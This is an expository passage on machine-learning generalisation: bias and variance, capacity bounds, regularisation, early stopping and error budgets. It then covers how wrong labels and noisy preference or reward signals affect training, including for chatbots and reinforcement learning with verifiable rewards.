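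$$g_S(x) - y = \big(g_S(x) - \bar g(x)\big) + \big(\bar g(x) - f(x)\big) - \varepsilon$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because g_S(x) − ḡ(x) is zero on average by the definition of ḡ, and the noise in a new measurement is zero on average and unrelated to the training sample. That leaves

$$\text{average of } (g_S(x) - y)^2 = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar g(x) - f(x))^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } (g_S(x) - \bar g(x))^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

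The noise is the irreducible error for squared loss. Bias is the distance between the true curve and the average fitted curve. A parabola has a large bias when the true curve has nine bends, because the average of many fitted parabolas still has only one. Variance measures how much the fitted curve changes from sample to sample. The tenth-order family in the noisy experiment contains the true curve and has almost no bias, so nearly all of its error beyond the noise comes from variance. The sum of bias squared and variance is called learning error in the study of the Fragile Families predictions.

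Nobody can calculate the bias and variance of a real model from one training sample, since f is unknown and there is only one g_S. In simple cases, however, theory gives the result exactly. In another lecture, Abu-Mostafa considers least-squares fitting with k coefficients and N points when the family contains the truth. On average,

$$\text{training error} = \sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac{k}{N}\Big), \qquad \text{error on new measurements at the same inputs} = \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{k}{N}\Big)$$

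A tenth-order polynomial has k = 11. With 110 points, the training error is 0.9σ² and the error on new measurements is 1.1σ². With 22 points, they are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ². With 11 points, the curve passes through all of them, so the training error is zero, but the error on new measurements is 2σ². Half of that is the noise in the new measurement, and the other half is the noise in the old one, which the curve reproduces. Training error below σ² comes from fitting noise, and even a correctly chosen model fits some. Between the measured points, a high-order polynomial can be much further off than these formulas give, which is how the test error could reach 9.00.

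The error of yes-or-no predictions behaves in a similar way, though it doesn't split up so neatly. Suppose 30% of patients with one particular record return to hospital, and a model predicts each case by a majority vote among k past patients with that record. If k is 1, each past patient is their own nearest match, so the training error is zero, while the true error is 42%, as with the nearest-neighbour rule. If k is 3, two other patients can outvote a past patient's own outcome, so the training error rises to 21%, while the true error falls to about 39%. If every past patient with the record votes, both errors are about 30%, the lowest true error possible from that record. In this example, each increase in k lowers the true error and raises the training error.

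### Choosing from too many models

Overfitting can also be described as a problem of selection. One of 20 models can do best on a small test set by luck, and training can pick a model from a large family for the same reason. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot, because among enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye.

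The comparison leads to a formula. For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of the true error exceeding the training error on n examples by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If training chooses from a finite set H containing |H| models, the probability that at least one of them is this misleading is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the set satisfies

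$$L_D(h) \;\le\; L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The inequality holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. The square root is an upper limit on the generalisation gap.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past patients and wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. For one model fixed in advance, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. A family with 100 yes-or-no settings contains 2^100 models, about a million trillion trillion, but the limit rises only to 6 points because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of models. If a model from this family misclassifies 8% of past patients, the hospital can be fairly confident that its true error is at most 14%.

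With 2^10,000 models, the limit is 59 points. A model with no training error could then have a true error of up to 59%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so the guarantee is close to useless. There are also 2^10,000 ways to assign yes-or-no labels to 10,000 patients, so a family this large can contain a model for every possible set of labels. Some model in it would then fit perfectly even if the labels were random.

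Seldin gives an example in which both the guarantee and the learning fail. A university has 2n students, and a model is trained on n of them, drawn at random, to predict from a student's ID number alone whether their birthday falls on an even or odd day. The family contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. One of these fits the sample perfectly, but at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the model's predictions for them are no better than chance. Its true error is therefore at least 1/4 on average, despite a training error of zero.

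The formula makes the usual assumption that old and new cases come independently from the same source, and it also requires the analyst to fix the set of models before looking at the data. An analyst who tries several families of models and reports only the last has chosen from all of them, so the set should include them all.

A large limit means only that this argument can't show that the model is good. The model may still predict well, as some very large networks do even though their limits are far above 100%.

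### Capacity and structural risk minimisation

Most families contain infinitely many models. A straight line dividing a chart of patients by age and blood pressure can take any position or angle, so ln|H| is infinite and the formula fails. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different ways a family can label a given set of points, rather than the models themselves. Two lines that give every patient in the training data the same label count as one.

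A family's capacity is its flexibility in fitting different labels. The most common measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat chart, it is 3. A line can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but it can't do the same for any four points. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

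Once the number of points, n, exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings the models can produce grows much more slowly than 2^n. For lines it is at most n² − n + 2, or about 100 million for 10,000 points, far fewer than 2^10,000. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a version of the limit that uses this count in place of the number of models. For lines, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this limit is just under 10 percentage points, even though there are infinitely many lines.

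As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the central theorem of the field is that training error becomes a reliable guide to true error across a whole family of rules, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the family's capacity is finite. A family can have infinite capacity even with only one adjustable weight. For example, rules that answer "yes" wherever a sine wave is positive differ only in the wave's frequency, but a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points.

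The theorem gives a smaller limit on the generalisation gap for families with lower capacity, but if the capacity is too low, even the best model in the family may have high error, which is called underfitting. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation balances overfitting against underfitting. The developer arranges families in order of increasing capacity, each containing the one before, and chooses the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for its family's capacity. The penalty is the limit on the generalisation gap, increased slightly to allow for the choice between families.

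For instance, suppose that 10,000 examples and three families give these results:

| Models in the family | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 20% | 2.3 points | 22.3% |
| 2^100 | 12% | 6.1 points | 18.1% |
| 2^1,000 | 4% | 18.7 points | 22.7% |

Minimising training error would select the model with 4% training error. Structural risk minimisation selects the one with 12%, because the largest family lowers training error by 8 points but raises the penalty by more than 12.

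In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991) applied the method to recognising handwritten digits. They varied the capacity of simple classifiers and reported that the setting with the lowest guaranteed error, calculated from the theory, was very close to the one with the lowest test error. This suggests that the penalty can lead to a good compromise even when the guaranteed error is too pessimistic to predict test error well.

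Still, developers seldom use the method in this form. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) calls it a cornerstone of the theory but says validation is often preferable in practice. The penalty has to be large enough for the worst possible source of data, while a validation set measures error on data from the actual source.

### Penalties on large weights

Regularisation is any device that makes a learning method prefer simpler or smaller solutions over a closer fit. One of the oldest forms adds a penalty on the size of the model's weights to the training loss:

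$$\text{minimise} \quad \text{training loss}(w) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Curves that swing sharply between points need large coefficients, so the penalty discourages them. Abu-Mostafa compares the penalty to putting on the brakes. In his example, a fourth-order curve fitted without the penalty passes exactly through five noisy points but is far from the true function almost everywhere else. With the penalty, a curve from the same family misses the points slightly and stays much closer to the true function.

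Shrinking a weight towards zero introduces bias, but it can lower the total error by reducing variance. Suppose that the correct value of a weight is 1 and that estimates from different samples have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Their average squared error is 1. Halving every estimate moves the mean to 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25, and reduces the variance to 0.25, so the average squared error falls to 0.5. If the correct value were 4 and the estimates were centred there with the same variance, halving them would give a squared bias of 4 and raise the error from 1 to 4.25. The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on the problem, and developers usually find it by testing different amounts on validation data.

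A penalty of this kind nearly always leaves some training loss that the model could have removed. At the weights with the lowest training loss, a very small step towards zero barely raises the loss but reduces the penalty by more. The weights that minimise the total of loss and penalty are therefore different, unless the lowest-loss weights were already zero. A classifier may still get every training label right, but its probabilities will be less extreme.

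In neural networks, the usual penalty is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested it on language models trained on only 200 million tokens of text, repeated several times. At the customary weight decay of 0.1, adding more passes through the text or more weights eventually raised the loss on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had tuned the number of passes for each. When they also tuned the weight decay, each larger model had a lower loss than the one before. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. A larger family therefore need not overfit more if the penalty is tuned for it.

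Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Averaging reduces the part of the variance that comes from these random choices. The average of three models, each with 300 million weights, had a lower loss than they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Large groups worked best when each model trained for longer, and with less weight decay, than was best for a model used alone. This made each model overfit more, but averaging removed much of the harm.

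Strong regularisation can worsen a model when overfitting is not a danger. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduced a measure of overfitting by about 70% when models were trained on the same text repeatedly, but it raised the loss at every computing budget when they were trained on it only once. Most language models have been trained with roughly one pass through their data. In a single pass, the model predicts only text it has not yet seen, so memorising can do little to lower its loss.

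### Early stopping and choice by validation error

Most networks learn in many small steps, and the developer can stop at any of them. Abu-Mostafa plots the errors of a network trained on noisy data for up to 10,000 epochs, or complete passes through the data. The training error falls throughout. The test error falls at first and then rises, as the network moves from learning patterns that also occur in new data to fitting the noise in its own sample. Early stopping means stopping training near the point where the test error is lowest. In a typical procedure, the developer checks the validation error every few epochs, stops when it has risen, and restores the weights from before the rise. Because validation error fluctuates, many developers wait for several bad checks in a row before stopping.

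Chan points out that the network's capacity stays the same throughout such a run. Its structure and data don't change either, so overfitting in this case depends on how long training lasts. Training normally begins with small weights, and it takes many steps to build up the large ones needed to fit isolated points. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. It also leaves some training error, because that error was still falling when training stopped.

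Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, show how early in training the loss on new text can start to rise. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the amount of text recommended for its size. Over 100 epochs, the loss on new text reached its lowest value, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose steadily until it was well above its value after the first epoch. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones during training, the lowest loss was 3.841 and came at epoch 28. The replacements changed from one epoch to the next, so the model was seldom trained on exactly the same passage twice, which made memorisation harder. The model still overfitted eventually. It was small and the shortage of text was deliberate, so the number 16 doesn't carry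 over to commercial models.

All these remedies have settings, such as the value of λ or the epoch at which to stop, and developers normally choose the ones that give the lowest validation error. In Abu-Mostafa's noisy experiment, they would choose the parabola, even though it had the higher training error. For the patients with the 30% return rate, they would let many patients vote. Some training error remains whenever the closest fit is not the best predictor, because training error plays no part in the choice.

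Validation also selects from a finite set of models, as Seldin observes, so the formula for |H| models applies to it. With 1,000 candidate models and 10,000 validation patients, the limit on the gap is 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for a single model, so a developer can safely compare many settings on a large validation set. With 20 candidates and only 100 patients, the limit is 17 points, so the developer learns little from comparing even a few settings on a small set.

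### The practitioner's error budget

An engineer with a disappointing model has to decide whether to fit the training data more closely or less closely. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide to running machine-learning projects, recommends comparing the lowest achievable error, the training error and the validation error. In Ng's example, a speech recogniser has a training error of 15% and a validation error of 30%. Ng takes 14% as the lowest achievable error because 14% of the recordings are so noisy that even a person can't tell what the speaker said.

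| Floor | Training error | Validation error | Training error above floor | Validation error above training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 15% | 30% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 0% | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 14% | 15% | 16% | 1 point | 1 point |

With a floor of 14%, fitting the training data more closely could lower the error by only about one point. The other 15 points suggest overfitting, for which Ng recommends more data, regularisation or early stopping. If people could understand every recording, the floor would be close to zero and the same training error would be about 15 points above it, a gap that a larger network might reduce. In the last row, the recogniser is nearly as good as it can be, although it gets about one recording in six wrong.

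Ng calls the excess over the floor "avoidable bias" and the gap between validation and training error "variance", and warns that statisticians define these terms differently. The budget helps developers decide what to work on next, but it doesn't measure the bias and variance in the earlier formula. Ng also treats a training error below the floor as a sign of overfitting. This is reasonable if the difference is large, because a recogniser with a training error of 2% must have memorised the transcripts of many unintelligible recordings. But a small difference is normal, since even the correct family of curves had a training error of 0.9σ² with 110 points.

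The irreducible error is usually unknown, so researchers often use human error to estimate it. The error of a person who has the same input is, like any model's, an upper limit on the irreducible error. Ng imagines a set of X-rays that people with a little training misdiagnose 15% of the time, junior doctors 10%, experienced doctors 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. The team's 2% is the best estimate of the irreducible error because it is the lowest error that anyone has shown to be possible. People can also help explain a model's errors, since a doctor can often see why a model misread an image.

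A poor choice of human standard can hide errors that the developers could remove. The online lecture *Understanding human level performance* describes a medical classifier with a training error of 0.7% and a validation error of 0.8%. If the developers treat a single experienced doctor's error of 0.7% as the lowest achievable, the training error appears to leave no room for improvement. If they instead use the 0.5% error of a team of experienced doctors, a better fit could reduce the training error by 0.2 percentage points, twice the gap between training and validation error. Differences this small are hard to measure, because on 10,000 validation images chance alone typically moves an error of 0.8% by about 0.09 percentage points.

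Human performance can also make the floor look too low. A doctor who has examined the patient knows things that are not in the X-ray, and may make fewer errors than any model could from the image alone. Developers who take that doctor's error rate as their target may keep fitting the training images more closely when the only errors left to remove are accidents of the sample. For tasks that people do badly, such as forecasting readmissions, human error may be far above the floor and a poor guide to it. Once a model does better than every available person, the comparison no longer shows how much further its error could fall.

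The lecture separates this use of human performance from its use in deciding whether to deploy a system. It suggests that a system that does better than a typical doctor might be good enough to deploy in some settings, even if a team of experts would do better still. That decision depends on how much error is acceptable, which the budget doesn't measure.

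## What wrong labels do to training

Training error measures how far a model's answers differ from the labels, so it is only as reliable as the labels. If a hospital's records miss some readmissions, a model that correctly predicts one of them is counted as wrong, and training adjusts the model to repeat the records' mistake. A label can also be correct but unpredictable, as when a patient falls on the stairs and is readmitted. Training can't distinguish this from a false label, such as one that misses a return to a different hospital, because both disagree with the labels of similar patients.

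### Three kinds of label noise

In the simplest kind of label noise, called uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Typing slips and misclicks come close to this.

With class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the correct answer. A hospital that knows only about readmissions to its own wards will record some patients readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted, but will hardly ever make the opposite mistake. Automatic labelling often produces this kind of noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that mark language models' answers during training. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a checker that used fixed rules to compare answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted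 33.6% of wrong ones.

With case-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the details of the case. Ambiguous and difficult cases are mislabelled more often than clear ones. Another checker in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Shared prejudice has a similar effect. If doctors tend to attribute chest pain in women to anxiety, they will fail to record heart disease more often in women than in men, and a second doctor may make the same mistake.

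Reported rates of wrong labels vary widely. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of English questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) were wrong. Many of these errors come from the ambiguity of ordinary language, so some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a large set of labels on the individual steps of mathematical solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5 to 20% as the usual rate of wrong choices when people pick the better of two chatbot answers.

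### Flips at a uniform rate

Suppose that each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability r, whatever the case, and that a model has a true error of e when compared with the correct answers. The model disagrees with a recorded label in two situations. Either the model is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − r), or the model is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)r. If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two possible answers. Adding the two probabilities gives

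$$\text{error against noisy labels} = e(1-r) + (1-e)r = r + (1-2r)\,e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model's true error is 2%, its measured error is 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. Even a perfect model would have a measured error of 5%. A developer who knows the share of wrong labels can work backwards from 6.8% to the true error of 2%.

The formula gives another reason not to aim for zero training error. In this example, a model that reproduced every label would be wrong about 5% of the patients in its training data. The harm to its predictions about new patients would depend on the model, and some large networks lose little accuracy.

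As long as the noise rate r is below one half, the measured error rises with the true error. The model that does best on noisy labels therefore also does best on correct ones, and a developer with enough data can find it without knowing which labels are wrong. When r is one half, every model has a measured error of 50%.

However, noise multiplies the differences in measured error between models by 1 − 2r, which makes the best model harder to identify. Chance variation in measured error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples to detect the smaller differences.

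| Noise rate | Measured error if true error is 2% | Measured error if true error is 4% | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 8.6% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 21.2% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 25 |

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) turned this argument into a guarantee. It showed that a learner that chooses the rule disagreeing with the fewest labels finds a nearly correct rule, given enough examples and a noise rate r below one half. The number of examples needed includes the same factor of 1/(1 − 2r)². The learner doesn't need to know r in advance, because the paper also showed how to estimate it. For example, if the family of rules contains the correct one, the lowest rate of disagreement that any rule achieves approaches r as the data accumulate.

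*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the guarantee to infinite families of rules with a finite VC dimension d. To reach a true error of ε at a noise rate of 1/2 − Δ, the learner needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving Δ, the distance between the noise rate and one half, therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

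Randomly flipping labels can even help if the flips change throughout training. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analysed a small network whose inputs had two parts, one with a weak signal about the label and one that was random. Ordinary training brought the training loss close to zero by memorising the random parts, and the true error stayed at 24% or more. The researchers then flipped a new, small random selection of labels at every step. The training loss could no longer approach zero, but the true error became very small when the inputs had enough dimensions. The changing flips limited how much the network could memorise about any one example, but it could still learn the signal, which all the examples shared. The wrong labels in a hospital's records don't change between passes through the data, so a network can memorise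 them.

### Boosting and the choice of loss

Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, although they gave an efficient method for one important family of logical rules. Practical methods therefore minimise a loss instead of the number of mistakes, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

Boosting, a well-known example, builds an accurate classifier from many weak rules, each perhaps only slightly better than guessing. Each round adds a rule that reduces the total loss, concentrating on the examples the current combination gets most badly wrong. Popular versions such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost use convex losses, which keep growing as the classifier contradicts a label more confidently. A flipped label on a clear-cut case can therefore produce a very large loss, and reducing that loss may worsen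 the classifier's predictions on other cases.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that wrong labels can make a broad class of boosting methods with convex losses no better than guessing. For every method in the class and every uniform noise rate above zero, they constructed a simple data set that the method learns well from clean labels, but on which it can't achieve an accuracy above one half with the noise. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights doesn't prevent this. They contrast these methods with boosters that arrange the weak rules in a branching program, some of which can learn accurately despite the noise.

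Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, blame the failure on the family of models rather than the loss. The boosters in the negative result produce linear separators, which are weighted sums of the weak rules. If 10% of labels are flipped and the correct answer is otherwise predictable, the right probability of a positive label is either 90% or 10% in every case. A weighted sum may not be able to give all cases the same level of confidence, while a richer family of models could. The negative result still holds for linear separators, but it concerns data sets built to make them fail. It shows that a low rate of random noise can do harm, but it is little evidence of how often boosting fails on ordinary data.

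### How class-dependent noise moves the decision boundary

Let a be the share of returning patients whom the hospital records as having stayed at home, and b the share of the other patients whom it records as having returned. If patients with a certain record have a true chance p of returning, the chance that their label is "returned" is

$$\tilde p = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

A model trained on plenty of these labels learns the recorded rate, p̃, and answers "will return" when it is above 1/2. As long as a + b is less than 1, this happens when

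$$p > \frac{1/2 - b}{1-a-b}$$

If the two rates are equal, the right-hand side is 1/2 and the noise doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose instead that the hospital misses 30% of readmissions and never records a false one. The right-hand side is then 0.5/0.7, so the model predicts readmission only for patients whose true chance of it is above 71%.

In the earlier example, a measurement at discharge identified a group of patients with a 55% chance of returning. The records would now show a rate of 38.5% for this group, so the model would predict "will not return" for all of them. Its true error on the group would rise from 45% to 55%. More data would only make the model's estimate of 38.5% more precise.

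If the hospital knows the two rates, it can restore the correct answers by lowering the threshold from 50% to 35%. This works because the recorded rate still rises with the true chance, so the model ranks patients in the right order. A hospital that only wants to telephone the 100 patients at highest risk can use the model's ranking unchanged.

Case-dependent noise can change the order as well. Suppose two groups of patients both have a 55% chance of readmission, but one lives near a rival hospital. The records miss 60% of that group's readmissions and 10% of the other's, so they show rates of 22% and 49.5%. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for patients near the rival hospital, and no single threshold could correct the error. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same mistake.

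### How a model can beat its labellers

Wrong labels don't necessarily limit a model to the accuracy of the people who supplied them. Suppose three people label each case, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such labellers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

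Most data sets have only one label for each case, but training can still average out labelling errors across similar cases. A model that can't memorise individual patients has to give similar patients similar answers, which amounts to taking a vote among their labels. Under uniform noise, labels that are 80% right could in principle train a perfect model. Its measured error against those labels would be 20%, so a developer who trusted them would think the model was no better than the labellers.

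Shared errors don't cancel in this way. If all three labellers learned from the same misleading textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time. In a less extreme example, all the labellers get the same 10% of cases wrong, and on the rest each is independently right eight times in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more labellers can't raise that above 90%. A model trained on their labels would learn the shared mistakes as if they were correct.

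Language models that act as judges make many of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes, and methods of combining them closed at most 11% of the gap to the performance of nine independent judges.

Some researchers have a model label its own training problems by treating its most common answer to each problem as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of these labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards based on them were right. When the most common answer is wrong, other wrong answers usually differ from it, so they correctly get no reward. But this training makes the model's answers more alike, so its wrong answers increasingly match one another. In a run from a different study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about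 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising.

### Correcting for wrong labels

If developers know how often each kind of mistake occurs, they can build it into the loss. They first write the rates in a noise matrix, with a row for each correct answer and a column for each recorded label. For the hospital that misses 30% of readmissions, it is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

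The first row describes patients who stayed at home and the second describes patients who returned. In forward correction, the model estimates the probabilities of the correct answers, and the developers multiply these by the matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. If the model estimates that a patient has a 55% chance of returning, the corrected chance of a "returned" label is 38.5%. Training compares the 38.5% with the recorded label, and the hospital uses the 55%.

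Backward correction changes the loss itself. For uniform flips at rate r, the developers replace the ordinary loss ℓ for a recorded label y with

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(y) = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell(y) - r\,\ell(y')}{1-2r}$$

where y′ is the other possible label. The average of the corrected loss over right and wrong labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. For example, suppose that r is 20% and that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, for an ordinary loss of about 0.11. The corrected loss is about −0.63 if the label is right and 3.03 if it is wrong, and the weighted average is again about 0.11.

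Both corrections need accurate noise rates, which the hospital might estimate by phoning a random sample of patients to ask whether they had been admitted elsewhere. Both also assume that the rates are the same for every case in a class. With backward correction, training also becomes unstable as r approaches one half, because the denominator approaches zero and the loss on individual examples varies greatly.

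Developers can use confident learning to look for individual wrong labels. They use cross-validation to get a prediction for every example from a model that didn't train on it. For each class, they average the model's predicted probability of that class over the examples with that label, and use the average as a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40% for "returned" and 85% for "stayed at home". If a patient labelled "stayed at home" has a 60% predicted chance of returning, that is above the threshold for "returned", while the 40% chance of staying at home is below the threshold for that class. They therefore count the patient as a probable unrecorded readmission. The developers use these counts to estimate the noise matrix, then remove or recheck the suspicious examples and train again.

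Confident learning is better suited to photographs of cats and dogs than to hospital readmissions. If a patient really had a 60% chance of being readmitted, there was a 40% chance of staying at home, so a label of "not readmitted" is probably right. Removing such patients would make the outcome look more predictable than it is. The method also relies on a model trained on the noisy labels, which will not flag a mistake that it has learned.

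Selecting low-loss examples, like early stopping, relies on networks fitting shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. After a few epochs, the examples with the highest loss are therefore more likely to have wrong labels. If developers think that 20% of labels are wrong, they might continue training on only the 80% of examples with the lowest loss. Some methods train two networks and use each to select examples for the other, so that a network is less likely to reinforce its own early mistakes. However, correctly labelled examples of rare cases also have a high loss. A hospital that used this method could discard the records of its few patients with an unusual disease and keep thousands of records with the same systematic labelling error.

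Wrong labels can be easy to learn. Zhu and Kang trained a language model on wrong mathematical answers that the same model had produced earlier. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. A filter that kept the easiest examples would probably have kept many of these errors.

Relabelling requires the fewest assumptions about the pattern of the noise, but it takes the most work. For the database questions, one researcher proposed each correction, another checked it independently, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Developers can reduce the work by rechecking only suspicious labels, but this misses errors that the model shares with the labellers. Relabelling also requires someone who knows the right answer, and in medicine even experts often disagree.

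### Wrong preferences in training chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question. The label is the answer the person preferred. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. If somebody clicked on the wrong answer, DPO raises the relative probability of that answer instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version called robust DPO, which uses the backward correction above to account for reversed choices when their rate is known.

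The assumption of a single known rate of reversed labels is doubtful, because people are more likely to choose the wrong answer when the two answers are similar. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested methods on two data sets in which the chance of a reversed label depended on the case. As the share of reversed labels rose, the accuracy of every existing method tested fell sharply. Ordinary DPO and a related method, SimPO, were the most sensitive, while methods designed for noisy preferences did somewhat better. The paper's own method, which learns to predict which choices are reversed, did best at every rate.

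When two answers are equally good, labelling either one as better is wrong. A method that only checks whether labels are reversed will still learn a preference from such a pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) therefore distinguishes reversed labels from uninformative ones, which should not train the model to prefer either answer.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used a second layer of labels to record which of two preferences is stronger. The researchers reversed 10, 30 or 50% of these labels at random. For both versions of their method, the correlations used to judge performance fell as the noise rose. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, every other score was also worse except one version's accuracy on data similar to its training set. The researchers attribute this exception to the noise reducing overfitting.

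Many developers first train a reward model to predict people's choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, compared reward models that predicted the preferred answer correctly 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They used each to train the same language model and had GPT-4o compare the resulting chatbots on 200 questions. When the 85% and 75% chatbots were compared, the 85% chatbot's win rate was only 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate, a difference that could easily be chance. The 65% reward model produced a clearly worse chatbot. If the mistakes had been uniform flips at error rate r, the factor 1 − 2r would have been 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the 65% reward model would have preserved less than half as much of the signal as the 85% one.

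### How much noise in rewards is tolerable

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on the code. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they disagree about how reliable the checker has to be.

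Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that moderate noise affects only the speed of learning. Let J be 1 minus the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This is the same quantity as 1 − a − b in the hospital example, and it equals 1 − 2r when both errors have the same rate. In their simplified model of training, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

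$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive while the model still gives a mixture of right and wrong answers. If J is positive, wrong answers therefore become steadily rarer, and with enough training they disappear. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights to write Python code, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

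The same experiments give less support to the claim that the outcome doesn't change. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 when trained with a clean checker. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were rejections of correct answers, and 14.6 if most were acceptances of wrong ones. Longer training might have closed these gaps. However, when *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added noise to the rewards of two small models learning school mathematics and gave them more attempts at each problem, the gap in accuracy persisted despite a substantial increase in computing.

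Lv and colleagues reported much greater tolerance. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 57,000 mathematics problems, and reversed the rewards for all its answers to a randomly chosen share of them. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less noise, and Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed at 30%.

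It is unclear how much the Qwen model learned from the correct rewards. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to". It still reached 70.21% before its performance declined. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the rewards mostly brought out that ability. If so, the result at 40% noise shows that the ability is easy to bring out, but it isn't evidence that noisy rewards can teach something new.

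The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a language model, 44 use a Qwen model.

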